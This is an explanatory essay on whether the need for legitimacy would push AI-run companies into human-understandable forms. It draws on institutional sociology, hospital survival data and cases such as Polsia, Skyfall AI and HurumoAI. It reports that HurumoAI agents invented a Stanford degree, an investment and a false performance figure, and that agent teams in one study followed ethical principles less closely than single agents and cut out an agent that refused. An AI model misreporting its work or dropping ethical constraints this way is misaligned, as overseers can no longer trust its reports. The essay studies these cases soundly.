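# Would the need for legitimacy keep AI-run companies in human-understandable forms?

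## What is legitimacy, and why might it constrain a company run by AI?

In sociology, legitimacy is the shared perception that an organization's existence and conduct are proper or acceptable. People may see an organization as legitimate because it serves their interests, because they think it is right, or because it is so familiar that they never question it. A bank officer opening an account, a clerk issuing a licence and a customer signing a contract all rely on that perception, since none of them can inspect everything a company does. Since the 1970s, sociologists have argued that organizations need legitimacy to survive and that seeking it makes them resemble one another.

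An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) make the day-to-day decisions, and few or no humans direct them. Such a firm could in principle do without departments, managers, meetings and job titles, which are most of the features that let an outsider find out who decided what. If the sociologists are right, banks, regulators and customers would hesitate to deal with a firm that lacked them. The firm would either fail or take on a human-legible form, meaning a structure whose owners, decisions and responsibilities an outside person can identify and check.

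Hardly anyone has studied this directly. In *New institutional theory and AI*, Rudko, Bashirpour Bonab and colleagues (2024) called the literature applying this school of sociology to AI "almost non-existent". The argument therefore relies on a theory about human organizations and on evidence from a few very new companies.

### From one founder to no humans at all

AI-run firms differ mainly in who makes the decisions. At one end, a single founder decides and many AI agents do the work. Further along, agents make routine decisions while a human owner sets the goals and approves the large decisions. At the far end, no human takes part in daily decisions, although a person may still be listed in the company register. Job titles are a poor guide to where a firm falls on this range. The drinks company Dictador appointed a humanoid robot, Mika, as its experimental chief executive. But according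 to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, human executives kept the major decisions and the robot served as decision support.

Polsia, which sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, is near the founder's end of the range. Mint's *The rise of million-dollar companies with just one employee* reports that by July 2026 it had 10,000 paying customers, revenue on course for $10 million that year, and no employee besides its founder, Ben Broca. Exame's *Unipessoas milionárias* (2026) describes Broca making the decisions while software answers messages, corrects code and processes refunds. Broca says he has raised $30 million from investors, according to Digi24's *Companiile cu venituri de milioane de dolari care au un singur angajat*.

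Polsia also hosts other people's businesses, which would belong at the far end if the descriptions of them are accurate. Priede's opinion piece *What Is a Company When No One Works There?* counts more than 1,100 of them, each with an "AI CEO" that plans, acts and reports every night. It is unclear how many are businesses in any full sense. When an interviewer for The Next New Thing said that few of them seemed to make big money, Broca answered that fewer than one in ten Shopify shops turns a profit, and asked for time.

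Skyfall AI is a middle case. The San Francisco startup buys small software businesses and has a network of agents, which it calls Steve, run them. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that Steve runs three of them, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Monthly revenue has risen 127.7 percent at one business, a second still earns 3 percent less per month than when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge. These results come from Skyfall, and outsiders cannot check them because the company withholds the businesses' names. In its press release, Skyfall wrote that revenue at the second business had "stabilized" and left out the shortfall.

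Skyfall AI had larger ambitions in July, when it set out to buy a business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, as Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. Skyfall spoke at the time of the "first fully autonomous company". Even then, humans would sign the legal paperwork, set up the first systems and file the taxes, while the AI did everything else, one of the startup's investors explained in NextView Ventures' *Beyond the Next Word*. The version that Skyfall launched in November leaves more decisions to the owner. Its software sorts each proposed action into one of four levels: run it, run it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For instance, an owner could let Steve refund up to $30 without asking and hold back anything larger. Skyfall's technology chief, Kaheer Suleman, says in Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* that he thinks humans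 should always remain accountable to some extent.

So the tasks that stay with people include many that outsiders look at, as a theory of legitimacy would predict. This is weak evidence, because owners have another good reason to keep the power of approval, which is that agents still make mistakes. Stanciuc reports that during a website update, two of Skyfall's agents kept handing the same job back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it.

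Humans also still work at the companies that buy these firms. Skyfall has 25 staff, according to The Logic. The founder of Rocketable, another buyer of software firms, writes on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator that he will probably need to hire a small team to build the platform that runs his acquisitions without employees.

### Structure as ceremony

The theory began as an attempt to explain why ordinary bureaucracies all have formal structures that their work often doesn't follow. Sociologists had long held that companies adopt departments, written rules and organization charts because these coordinate complicated work well. But researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding rules that people broke and decisions that nobody carried out.

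Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organization's formal structure (its blueprint of offices, positions, programs and policies) from its day-to-day work. They argued that much of this structure comes from outside. Law, schools, professions and public opinion define the parts a proper organization has, and the organization adopts them. Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs about proper structure "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether the parts improve the work, though the beliefs may well be true.

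For example, a firm's managers may commission an econometric forecast that nobody reads or believes. The forecast still reassures investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently. Omitting such practices saves money but carries a risk. Once modern medicine was established, a large employer that arranged no medical care for its workers looked negligent to workers, insurers and courts, and it paid higher premiums and faced legal liability as a result.

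Meyer and Rowan's most important proposition for AI-run firms, drawn from cases like these, is that organizations gain legitimacy by building socially approved elements into their formal structure. That legitimacy brings resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not those elements make the organization more productive. Conversely, "organizations which innovate in important structural ways bear considerable costs in legitimacy". A firm with no managers would be an extreme case of such innovation.

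The paper is theoretical and offers illustrations rather than data, so it cannot establish how large those costs are. Meyer and Rowan proposed tests, including an experiment in which banks would decide how much to lend to organizations that differ only in how far they have adopted the approved structures and in how established those structures are around them.

Meyer and Rowan also did not expect legitimacy to matter equally everywhere. Efficiency often decides who succeeds when customers can easily judge the output, but organizations whose output is hard to judge, such as schools, depend far more on the right credentials and categories to survive. Someone who buys a small software tool can usually find out quickly whether it works, so by Meyer and Rowan's account, customers of the businesses that Skyfall buys should be among those who care least about form. The bank, however, needs to know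 who stands behind the money, and it can't learn that by trying the product.

### Why organizations in one field grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organizations are so similar. They argued that the state and the professions had become the main cause, rather than competition, which forces organizations to copy the most efficient form or close. In their account, managers who rationally try to change their own organizations end up making them all more alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. The article became the most cited in its journal's history, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*.

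DiMaggio and Powell identified three mechanisms. One is coercive pressure, which comes from political influence, law and the parties an organization depends on. For example, companies write safety rules and put up No Smoking signs (a case from Meyer and Rowan) partly because the state can close the building of a firm that has none.

Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy others under uncertainty. Powell saw something like it among students, according to Stanford GSB. Before job interviews, they would dash into the bathrooms in colourful clothes and come out in muted business clothes. Presumably few of them knew what the interviewer wanted, so looking like everyone else was the safe choice.

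Normative pressure comes from professional training and standards. Meyer and Rowan observed that after psychology produced a theory of personnel selection and certified specialists in it, personnel departments appeared in organizations of all sorts.

None of this makes similarity inevitable. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell did not mean to rank convergence above divergence, and Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that recent research treats convergence as one potential outcome when practices spread. Convergence also doesn't have to be toward human forms, since AI-run firms might grow more like one another and less like other firms if they copy one another.

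### Changing or failing

A population of firms can become legible to humans through adaptation or selection. In adaptation, existing firms change, as when an AI-run shop that loses its payment account appoints a director and applies again. In selection, individual firms stay the same, but those without a recognized form fail more often, so recognized forms make up a larger share of the survivors. Meyer and Rowan described both processes, with existing organizations adding approved parts and deviant ones failing. Population ecology, which Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures* dates to roughly the same years as their work, mainly emphasizes selection.

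Selection can be slow. Suppose that half of 100 firms have an accountable human (a named person who is legally responsible for what the business does) and half do not, and that 10 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second fail each year. After five years, about 30 of the first group and 16 of the second remain, so firms with an accountable human make up 64 percent of the survivors. After ten years they make up 76 percent, which means that nearly a quarter of the surviving firms still have no accountable human, despite a decade of failing at twice the rate.

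That calculation also assumes that nobody founds new firms. If people found *f* firms of a given kind each year and a share *d* of them fails each year, their number settles at *f*/*d*, where foundings equal failures. So if firms without an accountable human failed twice as often as other firms, but people also founded them twice as often, the two kinds would settle at equal numbers. Agents may make founding firms much cheaper, and Priede imagines a thousand AI-run companies testing new ideas almost for free. Selection would remove firms without an accountable human only if they faced a much larger penalty or a barrier to being founded.

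A firm made of software could adapt far faster than one run by people, perhaps in an afternoon, but it could just as easily change only the part that the bank sees.

### The argument in five steps

Applied to AI-run firms, the theory yields this argument:

1. AI-run firms need bank accounts, licences, contracts and customers.
2. Those who grant these things favour familiar human forms, such as a named owner and a director who answers for decisions.
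3. Firms without such forms acquire them or fail more often.
4. The surviving population is therefore human-legible.
5. Legible firms can be governed, because regulators, courts and creditors can find out who decided and hold that person to account.

Step 1 is hard to dispute for any firm that trades with the outside world. Even Priede, who expects agents to run nearly everything else, grants that a business still needs a person to register it and open its bank account. The later steps are more open to dispute.

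If a firm conformed only on the surface, step 5 would no longer follow from step 4. The firm might appoint a director who signs whatever the agents produce. The register and the bank would then have a name on file, but no information about how the firm makes decisions. Meyer and Rowan expected something close to this. They argued that organizations dependent on ceremony let their formal structure diverge from their actual work and try to minimize inspection. They never claimed that approved structures make an organization easier to control.

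Step 3 depends partly on competition. Meyer and Rowan described two routes to survival, legitimacy and efficiency, and a very efficient firm may be able to survive with less legitimacy. It could pay higher premiums, accept worse loan terms, lose some wary customers and still undercut rivals that pay salaries. Running without a payroll doesn't guarantee lower costs, though. Broca says that Polsia has saved him millions in salaries. According to Digi24, he also says that he lost money for as long as he served customers with Anthropic's Claude, which charges by use, and that he has since moved to free Chinese models.

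Step 2 takes the rules as given, but organizations often help write them. In Meyer and Rowan's example, car makers try to shape public opinion about what makes a car desirable, legal standards for what makes one satisfactory, and court rulings on when a manufacturer is liable. Businesses that profit from AI management could also press for a company form that needs no human manager, and bills in Delaware and Argentina already point in that direction.

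The same step assumes that the judges are human. A gatekeeper is a body whose approval a firm needs to trade, such as a bank, an auditor or a company registrar, and it is the people who work there who prefer familiar human forms. Software that took over their checks might require complete transaction records in a machine-readable format and ignore the organization chart. A firm could then pass every check even if no person could work out who was in charge.

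## Do organizations that lack legitimacy fail more often?

According to step 3 of the argument, firms without a recognized form either acquire one or fail more often. Sociologists have tested the claim about failure by following whole populations of human organizations for years and recording which ones closed. Charities, child care centres and hospitals with outside approval were more likely to survive than those without it, and the difference was large among hospitals. It is harder to show that the approval kept them open, because approval tends to go to organizations that are bigger, older and perhaps better.

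### Why young organizations die

Young organizations close more often than old ones, a pattern sociologists call the liability of newness. This could be because people in a new organization haven't yet learned to work together, or because funders, clients and officials hesitate to rely on one they don't know. *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) compared these explanations among voluntary social service organizations in Toronto and found more support for the second.

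Tucker, Singh and Meinhard (1990), in *Organizational Form, Population Dynamics, and Institutional Change*, counted 451 of these organizations founded in metropolitan Toronto between 1970 and 1982. The 1986 study used simple signs of outside acceptance. Ruef and Scott (1998), in *A Multidimensional Model of Organizational Legitimacy*, describe these as a charitable registration number from Revenue Canada, the tax agency, and a listing in a municipal directory. Neither measures how well an organization helped its clients.

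Whether young organizations fail from internal or external causes matters a good deal for AI-run firms. A new firm could start with copies of agents that already run an established one, and so skip much of the time that human colleagues need to learn to work together. If poor coordination were the main danger for young organizations, such a firm might largely avoid it, although software agents can also coordinate badly, as when Skyfall's two agents passed a job back and forth. But copying agents would not make outsiders any more familiar with the firm.

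Outside acceptance can matter more as competition increases. Ruef and Scott cite work by Joel Baum and Christine Oliver on child care, also in Toronto. Between 1971 and 1987, child care organizations with ties to established institutions had a significant survival advantage, and the advantage grew as competition intensified. Perhaps parents and funders with many centres to choose from can pass over one that nobody vouches for. How much the ties helped depended on how legitimate the ties themselves were. If the same pattern held for AI-run firms, many new low-cost competitors would make a recognized endorsement more valuable.

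### Approval and survival in 143 hospitals

Ruef and Scott followed 143 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area from 1945 to 1990, leaving out federal, psychiatric, rehabilitation and convalescent hospitals. In that time, 65 stopped operating as separate hospitals, an average of about 1.6 percent of the existing hospitals each year. Forty dissolved, eleven became something else, such as a nursing home, ten were bought by other hospitals and four merged as equals.

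Ruef and Scott measured legitimacy by recording which of seven accreditations and memberships each hospital held each year, then combining them statistically into two scores. Managerial legitimacy is approval of how a hospital is run, and mainly reflects membership of the American Hospital Association, its Californian counterpart and Blue Cross, an association of health insurers. Technical legitimacy is approval of the hospital's medical work, and mainly reflects accreditation to train medical students and residents, along with approval by the American College of Surgeons.

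Studies like this one report hazard rates, which are the rates at which organizations that still exist fail, usually per year. A hazard ratio divides one such rate by another, so a ratio of 0.6 means that one group fails at 60 percent of the other's rate.

Ruef and Scott controlled for each hospital's age, size, ownership and chain membership, as well as the local supply of doctors and how urban the county was. Their coefficients imply that a hospital one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above the mean in technical legitimacy left the population at half the rate of an average one, a hazard ratio of 0.50. The ratio for managerial legitimacy is 0.62. Ruef and Scott estimate that the most highly approved teaching hospitals, such as Stanford's, improved their chances of survival about fivefold over hospitals with average technical legitimacy.

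They also expected the value of each kind of approval to change over time. The table shows the reduction in the yearly exit rate that their estimates imply for each standard deviation increase in legitimacy.

| Period | Who shaped the sector | Technical legitimacy | Managerial legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1965 | Doctors and local communities | 43% | 43% |
| 1966–1982 | The federal government, as funder and regulator | 56% | 54% |
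| 1983–1990 | Competing providers tied together by contracts | 50% | 64% |

Technical approval helped most when public officials were distributing money and needed criteria they could defend. Managerial approval helped most when hospitals had to choose partners from across the region or the country. Ruef and Scott reason that distant partners' managers are too hard to judge informally, so organizations rely on formal endorsements instead. AI-run firms would deal with strangers from their first day, so by this reasoning formal endorsements should be important to them.

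The differences between periods are much less certain than the overall effect. For managerial legitimacy, the 95 percent confidence interval is a reduction of 26 to 82 percent in the last period, which overlaps heavily with the 21 to 59 percent in the first. The effect of technical legitimacy in the first period is only marginally significant. The 65 exits are spread over three periods, and Ruef and Scott call these results preliminary.

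Two other findings are relevant to unusual firms. Specialist hospitals, such as those for children or for tuberculosis, scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower in managerial legitimacy than general hospitals. Ruef and Scott suggest that specialists had few similar hospitals to imitate and found it harder to fit standard administrative norms. By their pooled estimate, that gap alone would raise the exit rate by roughly 40 percent. Belonging to a chain was associated with an exit rate about 60 percent lower, and Ruef and Scott think reputation may explain part of the benefit. A small AI-run business might similarly benefit from a parent company's reputation, in which case the parent's form would matter more to outsiders than the business's own.

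### How fast would selection change a population?

Suppose 1,000 firms have an endorsement, such as a licence or accreditation, and 1,000 do not. If 10 percent of the unendorsed firms fail each year and the hazard ratio for endorsed firms is 0.6, close to the hospitals' figure for managerial legitimacy, then about 6 percent of the endorsed firms fail each year. After ten years, about 349 unendorsed firms (1,000 × 0.90¹⁰) and 539 endorsed firms (1,000 × 0.94¹⁰) remain, so the endorsed share has risen from 50 percent to 61 percent. The share takes 51 years to reach 90 percent, when only 47 of the original 2,000 firms are left.

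The speed depends heavily on how often firms fail in the first place. Each row of this table uses a hazard ratio of 0.6.

| Yearly failures, unendorsed | Yearly failures, endorsed | Unendorsed left after ten years | Endorsed left after ten years | Endorsed share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 817 | 886 | 52% |
| 10% | 6% | 349 | 539 | 61% |
| 50% | 30% | 1 | 28 | 97% |

Hospitals belong near the top row, where selection barely changes the population in a decade. Small online businesses probably fail much faster. If half of the unendorsed ones closed every year, selection would remove nearly all of them within ten years, but it would also remove nearly all the endorsed ones. Almost every firm trading by then would be a newcomer, so the mix of firms would depend mostly on what kinds people had been founding.

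If people founded equal numbers of endorsed and unendorsed firms every year, a hazard ratio of 0.6 would eventually bring the endorsed share to 62.5 percent, whichever row of the table applies. For that share to reach 95 percent, unendorsed firms would have to fail 19 times as often as endorsed ones, and none of the average effects in the hospital study is close to that large.

Legitimacy may also affect how many companies are founded. Ruef and Scott describe research by Hybels, Ryan and Barley on American biotechnology from 1971 to 1989, in which more companies started up when the business press's accumulated coverage was more favourable. If founders of AI-run firms respond to public opinion in the same way, hostility would reduce the number of such firms before any bank turned them down. Investors or the science itself might also explain the correlation, since promising discoveries attract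 both good press and new companies.

### Does conformity win approval and money?

The theory also requires that resembling other organizations first wins an organization their approval and that of its regulators. In *Does Isomorphism Legitimate?*, Deephouse (1996) tested this on commercial banks. Banks whose strategies resembled those of other banks had more legitimacy with regulators and the media, even after he accounted for age, size and performance.

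Regulators may have had sound reasons for this, because a bank with an unusual strategy may be a riskier bank. According to Ruef and Scott, Deephouse measured regulatory approval by the regulators' assessment of a bank's capital and the enforcement actions they had taken against it. He also measured resemblance in strategy, not in management, so a bank run entirely by software could count as highly conformist if it lent to the same kinds of borrower as its neighbours.

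Investors might also penalize companies that don't fit a familiar category, and many AI-run firms might not fit one. Zuckerman (1999), in *The Categorical Imperative*, treated stock analysts as critics who each review the companies in one industry. If an industry's analysts ignore a company that claims to belong to it, investors may doubt the claim. He reported that American public companies without coverage from their own industry's analysts traded at a discount between 1985 and 1994.

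This result has not held up well. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) Categorical Imperative*, failed to reproduce two of the original paper's three sets of results. Using data that Zuckerman shared, they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between analyst datasets. The findings also proved fragile under a wide range of other plausible assumptions and in a later period. They concluded that the data give companies little reason to manage which analysts cover them. Even where a discount exists, it may have a more ordinary cause. *The two faces of analyst coverage* attributes the low prices of thinly covered companies to investors' suspicion that insiders know more than they reveal and that managers may not serve the owners. An AI-run firm could well arouse the same suspicions, but it could answer them with better information and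 would not need to look conventional.

In *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, Heugens and Lander (2009) pooled the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They found that organizations that adopted the accepted forms and policies of their field performed better symbolically and substantively. Symbolic performance includes public endorsement and reputation, and substantive performance includes lower compliance costs and higher stock market valuations.

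The substantive benefit is less secure than the symbolic one. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander 2007), a working paper from two years before the published version, found symbolic gains from conformity but no substantive ones. The published version presumably rests on better analysis, but a result that appears between drafts is likely to depend on which studies the researchers pool and how they pool them.

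Heugens and Lander's other main finding in 2009 was that social structure only weakly influences what organizations do, which counts against the expectation that AI-run firms will adapt. The working paper found strong support for the effect of copying others, but mixed support for the effects of law, dependence on others and professional norms. Yet the argument that AI-run firms will take forms humans can understand relies mainly on law and dependence, because banks and registrars can refuse them.

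### Does approval itself keep organizations open?

Specialists generally accept that organizations lacking legitimacy fail more often. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) write in their review of the field, *Organizational Legitimacy*, that legitimacy "has been shown to affect" organizations' "performance and survival". The hospital study shows why the causal claim is less settled than that wording suggests.

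A well-run hospital would probably pass its inspections and stay open even if the inspections did nothing for it. Ruef and Scott had no direct measure of quality of care or finances in their survival estimates, and they used size partly as a stand-in for wealth. Before they added legitimacy, a hospital with twice as many beds had an exit rate about 30 percent lower. Afterwards the difference shrank to about 13 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. They suggest that small hospitals may have failed partly for lack of legitimacy, but the same numbers would appear if accreditations partly reflected resources that large hospitals tend to have.

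Some evidence suggests that approval is at least partly a response to an organization's form, not just its quality. Ruef and Scott point out that hospital oversight committees examined structure and procedure far more often than patient outcomes. Deephouse and Carter (2005) found that conformity raised the legitimacy of American commercial banks, but better financial results did not raise it for banks that were already performing well. However, an inspector who checks only procedures may still pick out the better-managed hospitals, since good managers tend to keep their procedures in order.

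Approval also often brings money. Donors to a registered Canadian charity can claim tax relief, for example, and accreditation to train residents gives a hospital young doctors who treat patients while they learn. Ruef and Scott warn researchers to separate the legitimacy a funder confers from the benefit of its funds. That distinction matters less for an AI-run firm than it does in sociology. A firm that cannot open a bank account will struggle to pay its suppliers, whether the bank thinks it improper or is only following a rule. Legibility depends on whether the bank insists on knowing who owns the firm and who answers for it.

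Losing approval may also be an early symptom of failure rather than a cause. A hospital that is already preparing to close, for example, has little reason to renew its memberships. Comparing organizations that narrowly passed an accreditation with others that narrowly missed it would avoid much of this problem, because the two groups should be nearly alike except for the approval.

Even a firmly established effect among hospitals might not hold for software companies. Charities, child care centres and hospitals are mostly non-profit or closely regulated, and their work is hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan expected legitimacy to matter most for such organizations. Ruef and Scott say that few organizations are evaluated as strictly as hospitals, although they saw formal standards spreading to other industries by the 1990s.

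The hospitals were also all easy to recognize as hospitals. Ruef and Scott write that by 1945 people took the hospital for granted as a way to provide care, and that few hospitals departed from the usual format. Their study therefore compares organizations that were all recognized but had different numbers of endorsements. An AI-run firm could be much worse off than a hospital outside the American Hospital Association if the people it deals with don't know what it is or whom to sue, but it could be better off if they see only an ordinary registered company with a named director.

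## How would pressure to conform act on a firm made of software?

An AI-run firm that outsiders hesitate to deal with might change its form instead of failing. In human organizations, such changes happen because managers fear a regulator or lender, copy firms they admire when they are unsure what to do, and bring habits from business school. An AI agent has no career to protect and no business school classmates, so the three mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell describe would each have to affect the firm in some other way.

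Coercive pressure would clearly act on a firm made of software, because banks and registrars can refuse to deal with it whatever its decision-makers feel. Mimetic pressure may hardly be necessary, since language models already reproduce human patterns from their training text. The effect of normative pressure is doubtful, because training a model only partly replaces the way a profession shapes its members.

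### HurumoAI, a startup with one human

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in mid-2025 and documented it on his podcast, *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists a conventional staff. Ratliff shared the top job with an agent called Kyle. Among the other agents, Megan was head of sales and marketing, Ash was chief technology and product officer, Jennifer was head of human resources, and Tyler was a junior sales associate.

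Within three months the agents had built a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for people trying not to procrastinate. By May 2026 the app had some users but had made no money. HurumoAI is one journalist's experiment, and its agents rarely kept working unless he prompted them. It can illustrate how the mechanisms might work in a firm made of software, but not how common or strong they are.

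### Coercive pressure works through access

When an office withholds a registration or a tax number, something inside the firm has to respond. That could be an owner who is losing money, or an agent instructed to keep the business trading, which would treat the refusal as a problem to solve.

HurumoAI met this kind of pressure on LinkedIn, where the agents had set up their own profiles. LinkedIn, whose terms forbid robots, soon removed every agent except Kyle, who posted startup advice and gathered more than 300 connections. Its marketing department then invited Ratliff and Kyle to speak by video to over 500 employees. The next day LinkedIn banned Kyle too, Ratliff said in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*.

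In this case, coercive pressure led to exclusion rather than conformity. LinkedIn prohibited agents from having profiles at all, so Kyle could not have complied by changing its title or manner. A company can, however, comply with a rule that every company must name a human director. LinkedIn also enforced its rule unevenly, since one department gave a platform to an agent that the company's terms prohibited.

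A much larger group of agents responded to barriers and explicit instructions far more than to expectations. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post. Every half hour, they fetch a checklist from the site and carry it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million Moltbook posts from a 40-day period. When the site changed a rate limit or a content filter, the agents' behaviour changed immediately. They ignored softer guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic, until it became a step in the checklist.

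Moltbook's agents responded to rate limits partly because they couldn't post faster than the site let them. Their response to guidance matters more for AI-run firms. Human managers often act on a regulator's hint, but these agents would have received a hint only if somebody had written it into their instructions. However, they had no goals of their own and no memory between sessions, so an agent with a business to run might pay more attention to what its bank wants.

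### Mimetic pressure is partly built in

Language models copy human organizations more readily than a manager who is unsure what to do, because the text they learn from includes job advertisements, progress reports and founders' biographies.

HurumoAI's job titles mostly reflect human choices, so they aren't a clear example of a software firm conforming. Ratliff created Kyle and Megan before he created the company, according to the WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*. On a Masters of Scale podcast, he discussed how and why he gave the agents certain personalities. The platform he used, Lindy.AI, sells "AI employees" with optional personas, email addresses and phone numbers. So a customer and a software vendor imitated the ordinary office, presumably because it is familiar and easy to use.

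The details the agents filled in themselves are better evidence. Ratliff prompted Kyle to create its LinkedIn profile. Briefly's *LinkedIn Invited My AI 'Cofounder' to Give a Corporate Talk-Then Banned It* quotes him as saying that Kyle combined its real experience at HurumoAI with events from a past it never had. Rock-Torcivia reports that Kyle also invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. Ash once gave a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40 percent, though no development work had taken place.

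All of this was false, but it was what one would expect a startup's founder and its chief technology officer to say. Ratliff's simpler explanation is that agents make things up when they don't know what is going on. Both explanations can be right. Ignorance would explain why the claims were false, and training on human records would explain why the agents came up with a degree, a funding round or a performance figure without an outsider having to demand them.

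### How agents organize when left free

If human templates were deeply built into AI agents, agents left to organize themselves should recreate departments and managers. Dochkina (2026) tested this in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, with more than 25,000 runs and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The table shows a pilot in which eight agents worked under four arrangements. An AI judge scored their solutions from 0.25 to 1.

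| Arrangement | Who chose the roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One agent plans the work and assigns it | The coordinating agent | 0.640 |
| Agents take turns and see the finished work of those before them | Each agent | 0.724 |
| Agents announce their intentions, then all decide | Each agent | 0.510 |
| Agents all decide at once, seeing only records of earlier tasks | Each agent | 0.503 |

In the experiment, agents that chose their own roles kept changing them. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names and took up new specialties with each task. Groups of up to 64 agents formed at most two layers of management. An outsider looking for the agent in charge of compliance would have found a different one from one task to the next, or possibly none.

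Agents did worst with complete freedom, because they could not see one another's choices and duplicated roles. Owners therefore have a reason to impose some order, but a fixed sequence of turns was enough, and a bank or a court would learn very little from that. Weaker models may need more structure. GLM-5, one of them, did about 10 percent worse when it chose its own roles than with fixed ones.

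Dochkina's tasks were synthetic, and no human graded the solutions. The instructions also asked agents to pick a role, so the idea of having roles at all came from the experimenter.

Human-looking structures may also make a firm perform worse. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, simulated 8,000 office tasks under seven arrangements. Compared with one agent working alone, a manager with subordinates lowered the chance of success by about 12 percentage points, and a debating committee lowered it by 24. Agents that shared a common record of the task and the evidence raised it by nearly 20. The proposed explanation is that information is lost at each handoff between agents, and that agents with the same weaknesses tend to repeat one another's errors.

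A simulation's results depend on how large its designer makes such losses. When Liu ran real commercial models, 12 times per arrangement, the differences in quality were small. A single agent scored 92, a chain of planner, solver and reviewer scored 89, and agents with a shared record scored 94. The single agent was by far the most efficient.

Competition may therefore push AI-run firms away from structures that outsiders recognize. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of when replacing employees with AI minimizes a firm's costs and risks. The model predicts flatter hierarchies but leaves out legal and political responses, so it describes what firms would do without most of the pressure for legitimacy.

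*Agents in the Wild* (2026) makes the opposite claim about free agents, that 27,269 of them on Moltbook spontaneously developed the same institutions as human societies within three to five days. The evidence is a count of topics, including 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy, but agents can write about governance without governing anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91 percent of those who started a thread never returned to it, and that 98 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Humans also started many of the site's viral phenomena, according to research cited in *MoltNet* (2026).

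### Model training is a weak substitute for a profession

Accountants and engineers learn what is proper at school and from their colleagues, and take those standards into every firm that hires them. An agent gets its standards from the company that developed its model. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists the decisions involved: who rates the model's answers, how to resolve disagreements between raters, which written principles the model should follow, and what it should refuse to do. Because a few developers make these decisions for many firms, agents' standards could be more uniform than those any professional education produces.

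A developer also differs from a profession in that it earns money from the firms whose agents it trains, and its decisions may follow the market or the wishes of the state as much as any professional standard. The agents, meanwhile, have no colleagues whose respect they could lose. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), agents follow a norm because training shaped their dispositions or because it suits their objectives, and they may override it when it conflicts with those objectives.

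Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether AI agents keep their trained standards when they work in an organization. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same business problems to one agent and to a team of agents. Ten of the 12 problems came from real cases in which American federal agencies had penalized companies. In one, the task was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done by making discriminatory loans. In the consulting tasks, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and intern emailed one another and produced a proposal.

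The teams' proposals were better for business but followed the developer's published principles less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale of adherence. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, but 2.3 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. In the teams, agents working on a narrow part of the problem overlooked the wider ethical constraints. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

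The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model behaves this way. An AI judge gave most of the scores, but human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams found the same gap in a sample of 74. The test also concerns a firm's behavior, not its form, and an agent could follow its developer's principles perfectly in a company with no directors.

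A human professional is harder to bypass when the law requires that person's signature. Colleagues can stop emailing an auditor who objects, but they still need the audit report. Licensed signatories could bring professional norms into an AI-run firm, as in Liu's examples of lawyers who remain accountable for advice that agents helped to prepare. However, the firm would hire them only because a law or a customer required it. Normative pressure would therefore depend on coercive pressure, and would affect only the decisions that need a signature.

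HurumoAI's agents appeared professionally trained but didn't behave that way. Kyle's imaginary Stanford degree is the clearest example. Jennifer, the head of human resources, once sent the company's human intern 11 messages in a minute asking how the work was going. Megan fired the same intern by voicemail, then wrote to her as if she still worked there.

### When many firms use the same model

Endacott and Leonardi argue in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* that AI makes organizations alike even without outside pressure. They call this endogenous isomorphism because the cause lies inside the organization. A vendor trains its tool on data from all its customers. The tool then picks whatever action most often achieves the vendor's chosen goal, and applies it everywhere. Each customer ends up with practices that suit the average user, often without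 knowing it.

Their example is a scheduling assistant from a company they call Time Wizards. They interviewed five of its developers and 15 users, and spoke to 13 of the users again six to nine months later. The assistant was designed to arrange as many meetings as possible, as soon as possible, which suited recruiters and salespeople. Users with other jobs found their weeks filling up the same way. One joked that the developers had forgotten to leave time for lunch. Another, a man at a startup who had spent much of his time alone on creative work, now had more meetings with strangers.

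The interviews make the process believable, but they cover one product and rely on what users noticed about their own calendars. Endacott and Leonardi did not measure whether the users' organizations became more alike. They also acknowledge the possible objection that the process is the "mere spread" of a practice and not the adoption of something people regard as proper. This matters for AI-run firms because a practice can spread through software without making a firm more acceptable to anyone.

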